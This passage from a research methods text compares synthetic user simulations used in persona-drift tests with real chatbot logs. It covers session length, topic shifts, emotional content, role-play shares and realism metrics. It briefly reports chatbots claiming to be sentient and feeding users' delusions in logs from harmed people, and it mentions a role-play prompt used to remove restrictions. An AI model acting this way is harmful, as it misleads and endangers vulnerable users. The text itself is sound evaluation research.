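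Synthetic dialogues that change topic less often than real sessions have too few topic segments, and those segments are too long. Longer sessions have more opportunities to change topic, so a fair comparison uses the number of shifts per ten turns or sessions of similar length. Otherwise, a 100-turn script with three topic shifts would appear more varied than a 5-turn session with one.

Returns to an earlier topic need a separate count. A user may ask about a sick parent, switch to a spreadsheet and later go back to the parent. A program that compares only neighbouring messages finds two shifts and misses the return. To detect it, the program has to compare each new segment with all the earlier ones and record a match when two are similar enough. Simulated users with a single assigned topic can't produce returns, since they never leave the topic.

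Topic shifts may affect drift. Lu and colleagues could use the user's latest message to predict a reply's position on their measure of the default character quite well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but they could hardly predict how far that position had moved since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). A sudden request for help with a spreadsheet might therefore bring a drifting model back to its usual character. If so, a test that never changes the subject would overstate how long drift lasts in ordinary use. However, the result comes from single-topic dialogues, so it isn't direct evidence about what happens after a shift.

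Real sessions also contain pauses, which most synthetic dialogues lack. In ShareChat, Yan and colleagues found that users took an average of 1,580 seconds (about 26 minutes) to answer ChatGPT and 931 seconds to answer Grok, excluding the most extreme 1%. A few long breaks probably raise both averages. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found that the vast majority of pauses within conversations were short, but some lasted several days. Yan and colleagues found almost no relation between how far a conversation had progressed and how long the user took to respond.

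If a target model receives only the text, a pause affects it only through what the user does in the meantime. People try the advice, talk to someone else, sleep, and come back with news or in a different mood. A simulated user has to invent such events, and is usually not instructed to. Researchers can record what share of real messages follow a break of more than an hour or a day, and check whether topic shifts are more common after these breaks. If they are, a few synthetic dialogues should include a user who comes back later.

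### Emotional content

A session can be emotional because the user came for support or because some of the messages express distress. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may mention a painful divorce, which is an emotional message in a practical session. Researchers should therefore label both the purpose of the session and the emotional content of each message. In a therapy-like synthetic dialogue, nearly every message may be about the user's problem, whereas a real person may mention it once and move on.

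If a session counts as emotional whenever at least one message does, the result depends heavily on length. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of neutral messages and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false flag in a session with *n* user messages is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n ,$$

which is 4% for two messages and 87% for 100. A set of 100-turn dialogues about gardening would appear to consist mostly of emotional sessions. The remedy is to compare shares of messages, or to compare sessions of similar length.

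Classifier errors are a problem even without this effect, because emotional messages are rare. Moore and colleagues used a model to label messages with 28 codes, such as suicidal thoughts or claims that the chatbot is conscious, and then checked ten randomly drawn messages for each code. The model flagged 49 of these 280 messages, about twice the 25 that a majority of human raters flagged, and both flagged only 19 of the same messages. The researchers recommend caution about any proportion based on a model's labels, including those that AI companies publish.

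The best-known figure for general use is Anthropic's estimate, reported by Moore and colleagues, that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", a category that covers emotional support, advice and companionship. The same researchers cite surveys with much higher numbers. In these, 24% of US adults said they had used chatbots for mental health and 16% said they had used AI for social companionship, while an estimated 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes every week.

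These figures are compatible because the surveys count people who have ever used a chatbot in this way, or who do so weekly, while Anthropic counts conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot about loneliness once and about cooking 200 times is included in the 24% but adds very little to the 2.9%. A researcher estimating the emotional share *p*ₖ of deployment sessions needs the figure based on conversations.

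Shares also differ between products. Yan and colleagues classified 63.3% of Perplexity requests as information seeking, compared with 34.2% of ChatGPT requests, and only 1.2% of Perplexity requests as self-expression. Their classifier agreed with human labels 82% of the time. The emotional share on a search product would be a poor estimate of the share on a companion app, and the 2.9% for Claude may be a poor estimate for ChatGPT. Even categories with similar names can differ between logs. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) therefore ignored ShareChat's own topic labels and relabelled all prompts from ShareChat, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with a single scheme, which includes a group for relational and emotional topics. Researchers should also use a single scheme to label synthetic and real dialogues.

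Drift tests contain far more emotional material than ordinary traffic. A quarter of Lu and colleagues' conversations were therapy-like, and a quarter of Reani and colleagues' scripts were about mental health. With Anthropic's figure of 2.9% as the deployment share, and sessions sorted only into emotional and other, the total variation distance is 25 − 2.9, or about 22 percentage points. The categories don't match exactly, but no plausible change of definition would eliminate a gap this large for a general assistant. For a mental-health app, though, 25% would be too low.

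Another quarter of Lu and colleagues' conversations were philosophical discussions about AI, and the target models drifted in these too. Such discussions need not be emotional, and without a category of their own they would be labelled general information or "other". Researchers who study drift should label questions about the model's own nature separately, because an error in the share of these questions could matter as much as an error in the share of emotional conversations.

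### Role-play share

Role-play has no settled definition. A narrow count includes only sessions in which the user asks the model to speak as a character. A wider one adds stories that the user and the model write together, companions with a fixed personality, and prompts such as the "Narotica" text in WildChat, which assign a character to remove restrictions. System prompts also give many commercial assistants a role, such as a tutor or a bank employee. The user did not request that role, and a log that omits system prompts does not record it.

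The role-play label should describe what the user or the system prompt requested, not how the model responded. Lu and colleagues had a judge model sort replies into full, partial and no role-play, depending partly on whether the model still identified itself as an AI. This is a sensible way to measure the target model's behaviour, but a researcher who used it to measure the role-play share of a log would miss every request the model refused.

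Role-play can also turn into sincere belief during a session. One person in Moore and colleagues' study first used the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. The researchers needed many rounds of revision before their labelling model could separate role-play from sincere statements reasonably well. A single label for a whole session would hide a shift from fiction to belief, so it is better to record where role-play begins and whether the user still treats it as fiction later.

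The choice of unit can change a role-play share enormously. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 sessions are role-play with 40 turns each, and the other 980 have 3 turns each. Role-play then makes up 2% of sessions. It accounts for 800 of 3,740 turns, or 21%. A service that charges for processing may instead count tokens, and the model usually has to process the whole earlier conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds *m* tokens, a session with *L* turns uses about

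$$m\,(1 + 2 + \dots + L) = \frac{m\,L(L+1)}{2}$$

tokens. The role-play sessions now account for 16,400*m* of 22,280*m* tokens, or 74%. All three percentages describe the same traffic. A share of tokens from one company's report is therefore not comparable with a share of conversations from another's. Emotional sessions raise the same problem if they are longer than average.

Automated traffic can also distort the role-play share. In WildChat-4.8M, the template about a chatty member of a gaming group would alone produce a share of about 6%, even if no human user asked the model to play a character.

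The designer of a drift test decides what share of it is role-play. Lu and colleagues gave the target model no system prompt, so none of their drift conversations began with an assigned role. Reani and colleagues ran every script three times, with the model's default manner, a sarcastic one and a cold one, so two thirds of the replies came from a model with an assigned style. Both designs suit their research questions. The first measures drift from the default character, while the second mainly measures drift from an instruction. An average over all of a product's sessions would mix the two kinds of drift in proportions that depend on the choices of its users and business customers.

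### Very long real chats

The sessions that cause the most concern about drift are much longer than those in most public logs. Some users of companion apps have donated transcripts that run to hundreds of turns. Moore and colleagues obtained the largest set described here, the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some participants responded to a survey open from September 2025 to January 2026, some came through the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed in this way, and others were referred by journalists. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard for a machine to read, or showed no evidence of delusions.

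The remaining logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages, or about seven turns, but the mean is 82 messages and the longest has 5,067. Fourteen people provided more than one conversation, and each of them had at least one with more than 560 messages (about 280 turns). A 100-turn test would end well before halfway through these long conversations, and a 15-turn test would cover only the opening. Among chats where the model is known, 81% were with GPT-4o and 12% were with GPT-5.

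The labelling model classified 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages as misrepresenting itself as sentient. The researchers confirmed by hand that 69 user messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic talk may keep people in the conversation, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to talk romantically.

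The percentages may be too high because the labelling model tends to flag too many messages, as the check on random messages showed. Two of the 19 people wrote or received 48% of all the messages, so figures for the pooled messages largely reflect those two people.

These logs can't provide a base rate, the share of all users or sessions in which something like this happens. The participants are in the study because they were harmed, and every log contains delusions because the researchers removed those that didn't. Nobody knows how many users the 19 participants came from, and there is no comparison group of people who had equally long conversations without harm. The study can be used to estimate how common romantic talk is among people harmed in this way, but not how often people who talk romantically with a chatbot are harmed.

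The logs are still useful for designing stress tests. They show that a simulated user may need to continue for hundreds of turns, carry text from one conversation to another and gradually become attached to the chatbot. One participant had the chatbot write a message that would preserve its personality, and pasted it into several conversations. A test that starts every dialogue with a user who has no history with the model can't reproduce that behavior.

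### Real sessions beside four drift tests

The table gives the available figures for real sessions and the settings of four tests. The units differ between rows, so it can show large mismatches but not small ones. It also does not cover combinations of features, such as sessions that are both long and emotional.

| | Length | Topics | Emotional sessions | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sessions | Median of 1 turn in WildChat-4.8M and LMSYS-Chat-1M, 2 in ShareChat; 3.7% of the original WildChat above 10 turns | Median of 1 or 2 intentions per ShareChat conversation, depending on the product | 2.9% of Claude conversations | No figure found |
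| Li and colleagues | 8 turns | No figure found | No figure found | System prompt assigned to the target model |
| Lu and colleagues | Up to 15 turns | One assigned topic | 25% therapy-like | No role assigned |
| Reani and colleagues | 100 turns | One continuous scenario | 25% about mental health | Assigned style in two thirds of replies |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | More than 100 turns | No figure found | No figure found | Assigned personas |

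## Comparing user behaviour on matched tasks

A test set that matches deployment in length, topics, emotional content and role-play can still give a wrong drift estimate if its simulated users behave differently from real ones. Researchers measure this difference by comparing real and simulated users on the same tasks, which separates what users want from how they behave.

### The matched design

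The researcher takes a real dialogue from the reference logs and has a language model summarise what the user was trying to do. A simulated user then uses the summary to attempt the same task with an assistant. After repeating these steps for hundreds or thousands of dialogues, the researcher labels the users' messages with the same set of categories and compares how often each label occurs in the real and simulated dialogues.

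The comparison is between whole sets of dialogues because two real people with the same task would also write different messages. One simulated user who thanks the assistant at every turn could be realistic, but a set of a thousand users who all do this could not.

Liu and colleagues published realsim, a framework of this kind, in May 2026. It includes about 1,000 real dialogues across 16 domains, such as cybersecurity, mental health, job applications and songwriting, with 50 to 95 dialogues in each. A model summarised each user's task in fewer than 20 words and left out personal details.

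Such short summaries leave out a lot of detail. One real user pasted in a complete medical case, with blood pressure, temperature and lung sounds, and asked for a diagnosis. UserLM, the model trained on real users' messages, was told only to ask for an analysis of a patient's case, and it made up a 13-year-old boy with a panic attack. The two dialogues nominally share a task, but the simulated one is much more emotional, which could matter a great deal in a drift test. A longer summary would prevent this, but it would also give the simulator more of the real user's own material, making it look more realistic than it would on a task the researcher had invented.

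The assistants usually differ as well. The real users in realsim talked to the models behind WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of them weak by current standards, while all the simulated users talked to GPT-4o mini. If real users complained more, worse answers may be part of the reason.

An alternative is to recruit people and give them the tasks. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, had 146 participants plan trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a new skill, and compared their 2,124 conversations with 1,856 simulated ones on similar tasks. This avoids losing context in a summary and relying on conversations with old assistants, but the participants had been assigned their tasks, so they may have been more patient or thorough than people with a problem of their own. The assistants also differed, since participants talked to one of several models,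 including Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0, while simulated users talked only to GPT models.

### Distances between two sets of labels

Let *p*ᵢ be the share of label *i* among real users' messages and *q*ᵢ its share among simulated users' messages. The total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| .$$

Suppose 80% of real messages contain no feedback on the assistant's last reply, 5% contain positive feedback and 15% contain some other kind. Among simulated messages, the shares are 40%, 45% and 15%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0)/2 = 0.40, so 40% of the simulated messages would need a different label for the distributions to match.

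Total variation distance doesn't distinguish between behaviour that simulated users leave out and behaviour that they add. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* does, because it has a direction. The forward and backward versions are

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} .$$

Forward divergence is large when recall is low, meaning that real users often do something simulated users rarely do. Backward divergence is large when precision is low, meaning that simulated users often do something real users rarely do. With natural logarithms, the feedback example gives 0.44 forward and 0.71 backward. The backward figure is larger because positive feedback is nine times as common among the simulated users. If a label is absent from one set, one of the divergences becomes infinite, so researchers usually apply smoothing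 first, adding a small amount to every share.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M) .$$

The example gives 0.13. The maximum is 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms, so comparing values across studies requires knowing which base each study used.

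Quantities such as words and turns need the Wasserstein distance. For sets of different sizes, the general formula is

$$W = \int |F_P(x) - F_Q(x)|\,dx ,$$

where *F*(*x*) is the share of dialogues with a value of at most *x*. When the sets are equal in size, this gives the same result as sorting and pairing them. If every real user wrote 150 words and every simulated user wrote 151, the total variation distance would be 1, its maximum, although the difference is trivial. The Wasserstein distance would be one word.

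Earlier work relied more on correlations. Liu and colleagues describe *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) as a framework that labels turns, for example by sentiment, and computes correlation-based measures from the labels. Mehri and colleagues cite it among studies that found systematic differences in vocabulary, sentence structure and style. A correlation can show whether simulated users vary in the same way as real ones, but it doesn't detect a constant bias. If simulated users say thank you three times as often as real users in every domain, the correlation across domains is still perfect.

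All of these measures depend on the accuracy of the labels. For a yes-or-no label, let *s* be the share of true cases that the labelling model finds and *t* the share of other messages that it correctly leaves alone. If both are the same for real and simulated text, the measured difference is

$$(s + t - 1)(p - q) .$$

With *s* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.9, a true gap of 40 percentage points would appear as 28. Simulated users therefore look more realistic than they are when the labelling model has the same error rates on both sets. If the error rates differ, the labels can show a gap where none exists, for instance because the model labels tidy synthetic prose more accurately than hurried human messages. The researcher should check labels by hand in both sets.

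Liu and colleagues checked their labelling model on 90 dialogues, 30 real and 60 simulated. The model was wrong in fewer than 5% of its decisions about personal information, and it was reasonably accurate for "no feedback" and "positive feedback" (F1 scores of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect). It labelled only 15 messages as explicit negative feedback, which is too few to show how well it recognises complaints.

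### How simulated users differ from real ones

Liu and colleagues compared eight aspects of behaviour: length, intent, feedback, emotion, personal disclosure, knowledge, language and errors. They tested seven simulated users: UserLM, and two versions each of GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3. One version had a generic persona ("a human user") and the other had an *informed persona* written for the task, such as a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes. They told the general-purpose models that people make typos, find typing an effort and spread information over several messages.

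The table gives the total variation distance from real users, in percentage points, for intent, feedback, emotion and disclosure. The other two columns are plain averages.

| | Words per dialogue | Intent | Feedback | Emotion | Disclosure | Grammar-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – | – | – | 9.2 |
| UserLM | 90 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 | 2.1 |
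| GPT-4o mini, informed | 524 | 29.6 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 14.9 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 23.8 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 57.9 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 412 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 89.0 | 2.0 |

#### Length

The real users wrote about 21 words per turn, while GPT-5.2 with an informed persona wrote about 300. The Wasserstein distance between their length distributions was 1,951 words per dialogue, almost the same as the difference between the averages. So when both sets are sorted by length, GPT-5.2's dialogues are at least as long as the real ones at almost every rank. A few enormous messages could still account for much of GPT-5.2's average. Much of the extra length came from the informed persona, since GPT-5.2 wrote less than a third as much without one.

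People also wrote less in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 37 tokens per turn compared with 178 for simulated users. They took slightly more turns (4.4 compared with 3.8) because they tended to work out a plan step by step, whereas simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once.

#### Feedback and politeness

All six general-purpose versions gave much more positive feedback than real users. The gap was wider in the planning tasks. Wang and colleagues found positive feedback in 99.6% of simulated conversations and 25% of human ones. Users gave no feedback in 72% of the human conversations. The total variation distance between simulated and human feedback is 0.75 across four categories (positive, purely negative, mixed and none). Simulated users also promised to follow the assistant's advice in 96% of conversations, and real users did so in 14%.

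The same study classed 99.8% of the simulated conversations as polite. Of the human conversations, it classed 4.7% as polite, 95% as neutral and 0.1% as impolite. Telling an overly polite simulator to be unfriendly would therefore make it unrealistic in a different way.

#### Disclosure

Simulated users in realsim revealed more about themselves than real users did, and often mentioned invented relationships, past actions and future plans. Informed personas made this considerably worse for all three general-purpose models, presumably because a model that receives a biography works it into the conversation. A dialogue can reveal several kinds of personal information, so the disclosure scores may not follow the usual scale from 0 to 100, but the ranking is clear.

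Personas are a common way to make simulated users more varied, but they can improve realism on one measure and reduce it on another, which a single realism score would hide. GPT-5.2's informed persona lowered the emotion distance from 5.2 to 2.1 points, the best result of all seven, but it also tripled the number of words and raised the disclosure distance from 58 to 91.5.

#### Emotion

Users simulated by GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 expressed too much emotion, often joy. Those simulated by GPT-5.2 and UserLM were much closer to real users, but a small distance is weak evidence that a simulator reproduces a rare behaviour. If 2% of real sentences are sad and no simulated sentence is, the missing sadness adds at most 0.02 to the total variation distance.

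Simulated users can also match real users' overall rate of an emotion but express it in the wrong conversations. Real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when looking for brand names or music recommendations, a pattern UserLM didn't reproduce. Its overall emotion distance was the second smallest, but its emotions had the weakest correlation with real ones across domains (0.47, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with an informed persona). For a drift estimate, the domains with the most emotional conversations are worth comparing separately, although with only 50 to 95 dialogues per domain, the figures are imprecise.

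Explicit instructions to be emotional can produce a caricature. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined simulated customers in a customer-service benchmark, some of whom had instructions such as "You are extremely distraught." Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions, including sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such behavioural instructions and 514 without them. Two drift tests that use the same script for a distressed user may therefore be quite different if different models play the user.

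#### Errors and intent

Simulated users vary in how often they make spelling mistakes. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 made far fewer than real users, but GPT-5.2 with a generic persona had an error rate close to that of real users. Typos are also easy to request in a prompt, so their presence is weak evidence that the rest of the behaviour is realistic.

Intent is harder to correct this way. Real users mostly asked for facts or a finished text, while simulated users more often asked for guidance or analysis. In job applications, for example, real users asked the assistant to write or edit a résumé, while GPT-4o mini, playing the user, asked how to improve one. The second request calls for coaching, so it might change the character the target model adopts even though the task is nominally the same.

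#### What the gaps could do to measured drift

Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to deal with and could make chatbots look better than they are. This is plausible for measures of task success. For persona drift, the gaps could push the estimate in either direction, and label distances alone can't show which. If a simulated user approves of everything, we can't see how the target model behaves after several rejected answers, which could hide drift. But a user who confides in the model, praises it and promises to do as it says might lead it to act like a friend instead of an assistant, which would exaggerate drift.

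### Why realsim says little about long sessions

Liu and colleagues limited the real dialogues to a single task and removed topic changes. They also didn't let simulated users stop before turn 4, and they ended every simulation after turn 10.

These choices exclude most of what is distinctive about a long session. A simulator's score would not change if it began to repeat itself at turn 20 or grew more affectionate until turn 50. Readers also cannot learn from realsim whether simulated users become impatient over time.

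A check for long drift tests should compare simulated and real users at similar positions in a session, for example turns 1 to 10 and turns 30 to 40, using only real sessions that lasted that long. It also needs a different way to match tasks, because a session about a spreadsheet, a sick parent and a holiday doesn't have one goal. One option is to give the simulated user a real conversation up to turn 30, have it write only the next message, and compare that message with the real one. This shows how the simulator behaves late in a session without influence from its own earlier messages, but it can't detect the small errors that can build up when a simulator continues from its own messages.

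### Comparing whole patterns of behaviour

Simulated users can match real users on each label separately but not on how the labels combine. For example, real users might complain in three words and simulated users in polite paragraphs, even if both groups complain equally often and their messages have the same average length. Mehri and colleagues (May 2026) therefore compared patterns of behaviour across the whole conversation.

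Each of 24 simulated users pursued the same goals as the real users in 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. For every real and simulated conversation, a language model then described how the user made requests, responded to answers, supplied background and wrote. It also classified what each message did, using two established schemes for labelling dialogue. The model was instructed to leave the subject out of the general descriptions, so "Python" became something like "the target artifact".

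The researchers converted each description into an embedding and used *k*-means clustering to sort the real and simulated descriptions together into 500 groups of similar behaviour. If a group contained 1% of the real conversations and 4% of the simulated ones, those were its shares in the two distributions. They then calculated the forward, backward and Jensen–Shannon divergences between the distributions.

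The Jensen–Shannon and KL figures from this study are not on a common scale. By definition, the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the forward and backward KL divergences. For GPT-5.4 on coding, that limit would be 0.13, but the published value is 0.248. The smoothing may have reduced the KL figures. Each measure can still rank the simulators, and the Jensen–Shannon values are the easiest to interpret.

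#### The floor between two sets of real users

A divergence means little unless we know how much two sets of real users would differ. Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one by a different WildChat user who had a similar goal, then compared the two sets. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
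| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was almost nine times as far from real users as real users were from each other. For writing, UserLM came closest, at a distance of 0.411, about 20 times the distance between real users. But UserLM had an advantage because its training data overlap with the test conversations. The best simulator without known overlap was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.466.

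The floor is close to what chance alone would produce. If two sets of *n* conversations come from the same distribution over *k* groups, random variation gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of very roughly

$$\frac{k-1}{4n} ,$$

which is 499/20,000, or 0.025, in this study. By this measure, then, different real users with similar goals were practically interchangeable as groups. The formula also shows why a smaller study can't simply reuse the published floor. With 200 conversations in each set, 500 groups would consist mostly of noise, but 20 groups would give an expected floor of about 0.024. Fewer groups needn't be a serious loss, since Mehri and colleagues found that the ranking of simulators hardly changed between 50 and 2,000 groups (rank correlations of at least 0.94).

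#### Do the groups mean anything?

To check the groups, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same group and one from another, and asked which was the odd one out. Participants chose correctly 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and mostly agreed with each other. They read only the descriptions, not the conversations, so the result supports the grouping but doesn't show that the model described the users accurately.

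Embedding the raw conversations instead of behaviour descriptions hides most of the gap in coding. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw text, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a divergence of 0.042 for coding and ranked as the second most realistic simulator. With behaviour descriptions, its divergence was 0.427 and it ranked 16th. UserLM rose from last place on raw text (0.170) to seventh on behaviour. Embeddings of raw text largely reflect the subject and the words used, which the matched design has already made similar. Synthetic and real dialogues may therefore be close in embedding space mainly because they cover the same subject.

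The description model may exaggerate differences, or respond to traces of machine writing that have nothing to do with behaviour. The low floor is some evidence against exaggeration, because the model did not report large differences between two groups of real people. The effect of machine writing is harder to rule out, because the floor was calculated only from human text.

#### Where the gap comes from

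Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly close to real coding users in how it made requests (0.126) and supplied background (0.202), but not in its style of communication (0.550). It reproduced some friction that people expect simulated users to lack, such as rejecting a proposed solution or asking for an alternative. It did not reproduce terse, businesslike users who just give orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm.

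The part of the description that assigns each message short labels such as "request" or "thank" was too unstable to be of much use, because it gave a divergence of 0.321 even between two sets of real coding users. A researcher who breaks a result down by part needs a separate floor for each one, meaning the divergence found between sets of real users.

The simulated users also resembled one another. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, far less than the divergence between any simulator and real users. Repeating a drift test with a second general-purpose model as the user is therefore a weaker check than it seems, because both models may fail to simulate the same kinds of users. Mixing two simulators that behave differently, with Gemini 3.1 Pro used for some conversations and GPT-5.4 for others, slightly reduced the coding divergence to 0.226, which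 is still eight times the floor.

Like Liu and colleagues, the researchers used a newer assistant for the simulated conversations than the real users had, so better answers may explain some of the gap. The floor doesn't account for this, because both sets of real users talked to the older models. The researchers also didn't test whether a smaller divergence leads to a more accurate evaluation of the assistant.

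### Training simulators on real users

Chat training teaches a model to be a courteous and thorough assistant, which may be why it is unrealistic when it plays a user. A little direct evidence supports this. Mehri and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on a writing task before and after chat training, and the earlier version was closer to real users (0.557 against 0.609, where lower is closer). They call this result preliminary because it comes from one pair of models on one task.

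To address the problem, UserLM was trained on the user's side of WildChat conversations. In realsim, it came closest to real users on intent, feedback, disclosure and dialogue length. In the clustering study, its communication style on coding tasks, which includes friendliness and formality, was the closest to real users' of any simulator (0.356, against 0.417 for GPT-5.4, the next best; lower is closer).

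However, part of UserLM's brevity comes from a filter. Liu and colleagues followed the developers' advice to reject any message shorter than 3 or longer than 25 words, as well as any exact repetition of an earlier message. UserLM therefore could not paste in a document or repeat a question word for word after a bad answer, as real users do. Its vocabulary was also much less varied than real users' (a score of 21 compared with 59), while that of the general-purpose models was more varied (112 to 153). UserLM also ended its dialogues at less realistic points than GPT-4o mini with an informed persona. The distribution of its dialogue lengths was 1.52 turns from the real one, about twice as far as GPT-4o mini's.

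UserLM's good results are hard to interpret because both groups of researchers tested it on conversations from WildChat, the collection it was trained on. Both warn that this may have helped it. It may have seen some of the test conversations during training. Even if it hadn't, it learned from the same population of users, which also gave simulators an advantage in Suh and Chang's experiments. A fair test would use sessions from another product and a later period.

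HumanLM is another trained simulator. Its developers used reinforcement learning to align the model's internal reasoning with the state of a real user, instead of only imitating the wording of replies. On coding tasks it performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, despite having only 8 billion parameters. On writing tasks it was behind both, and on communication style it was well behind UserLM.

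Zhu and colleagues left the model unchanged and put descriptions of real users into its prompt. Their system, RealUserSim, contains 7,275 profiles from WildChat-4.8M. A profile has up to 15 instructions with examples from the person's messages, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation or asking for more options when dissatisfied. To test it, they simulated 600 real conversations with and without the user's profile and had GPT-4o judge whether each pair matched on five aspects of behaviour.

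The match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. One of the five aspects, technical knowledge, inflates both figures because it matched in 93% of cases even without a profile. The average for the other four rose from about 7% to 33%. Language style remained the weakest, at 26%, because GPT-4o still produced polished prose when instructed to write badly.

The real conversations in this test were also with GPT-4o, which largely removes the problem of comparing users of different assistants. But GPT-4o also played the simulated user and judged the results, so it may have rated its own imitation too leniently or too harshly. Some information from the real conversations also leaked into the profiles. For 150 of the 600 conversations, the researchers removed all the examples from the profile but kept the instructions, even when a model had derived them from the conversation being reproduced. Interpreting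 the 45.3% also requires knowing how often the judge matches two real conversations by the same person.

To estimate drift, simulated users only need to have the right distribution as a group, not match real users individually. Profiles are useful for this too, because a researcher can draw them at random from the reference logs instead of inventing personas. But each profile averages a person's manner over all their recorded conversations, so it doesn't describe how that manner changes during a session, such as when a polite user becomes curt after several bad answers.

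## Testing whether a discriminator can tell the dialogues apart

A discriminator (a trained classifier or a judge model) can use any feature of the text, including those researchers didn't think to label. Its accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the distributions of synthetic and real dialogues, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

### Setting up the test

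The researcher first matches the two sets of dialogues on topic and length. Otherwise, a classifier can succeed by learning that 100-turn dialogues about loneliness are synthetic and two-turn questions about spreadsheets are real, a difference the composition figures already show. Matching on the number of turns loses little, because the test designer usually chooses that number. But the number of words per message is part of how a simulated user behaves, so matching on it would hide a real fault. It therefore makes sense to run the test both with and without matching on words per message.

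The test dialogues should come from users and scenarios that don't occur in the training data. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, collected 4,146 conversations between 897 people and a shopping chatbot. A random split of these conversations would put most people in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could do well by recognising individuals. If ten synthetic dialogues share a scenario about a failed exam, the classifier may also learn to label any dialogue about a failed exam as synthetic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, avoided both problems. They reserved 128 of 1,288 chatbot users for testing, and in a second experiment on Reddit discussions they kept two entire forums out of training.

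The discriminator can be simple or elaborate. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 19 features of the user's messages, such as words per turn and how often the user pushes back. Suh and Chang fed conversations to a language model and trained a simple regression on its internal representations. A researcher can also fine-tune a language model for the task, or prompt one to act as a judge, which requires no training data.

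A discriminator tests the simulated user alone only if the assistant's replies are hidden. Reference logs usually contain replies from older models, so a discriminator given the replies can tell the dialogues apart by the assistant model instead of the user's messages. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to identify which of three real logs a conversation came from. With each reply replaced by a placeholder, it was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With the replies visible, accuracy rose to 94.2%.

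The result to report is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the discriminator's accuracy on real dialogues and its accuracy on synthetic ones. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when the sets differ in size. Meshi and colleagues used 4,146 human and 3,549 simulated conversations, so a program that always answered "human" would be right 54% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

### What an accuracy figure implies

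Let *P* and *Q* now be the distributions of the matched real and synthetic dialogues, and let *A* be the set of all dialogues that the discriminator would call synthetic. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\bigl[Q(A) + 1 - P(A)\bigr] = \frac{1}{2}\bigl[1 + Q(A) - P(A)\bigr] .$$

The best possible discriminator calls a dialogue synthetic whenever it is more probable under *Q* than under *P*. For that choice of *A*, the difference *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) is exactly the total variation distance, so

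$$\max \mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\bigl[1 + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)\bigr] .$$

A balanced accuracy of 80% implies a distance of at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The distance may be larger, because a real discriminator can be less accurate than the best possible one.

The formula also converts the total variation distance for a single label into a balanced accuracy. In the planning conversations that Wang, Geng and colleagues compared, the distance for feedback alone was 0.75, so a classifier given only the type of user feedback could reach a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. A discriminator that is given the full text and scores 60% on such data must therefore be poor.

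Small test sets make the result uncertain. With *n* held-out dialogues, half of them real, a discriminator that guesses will score within

$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

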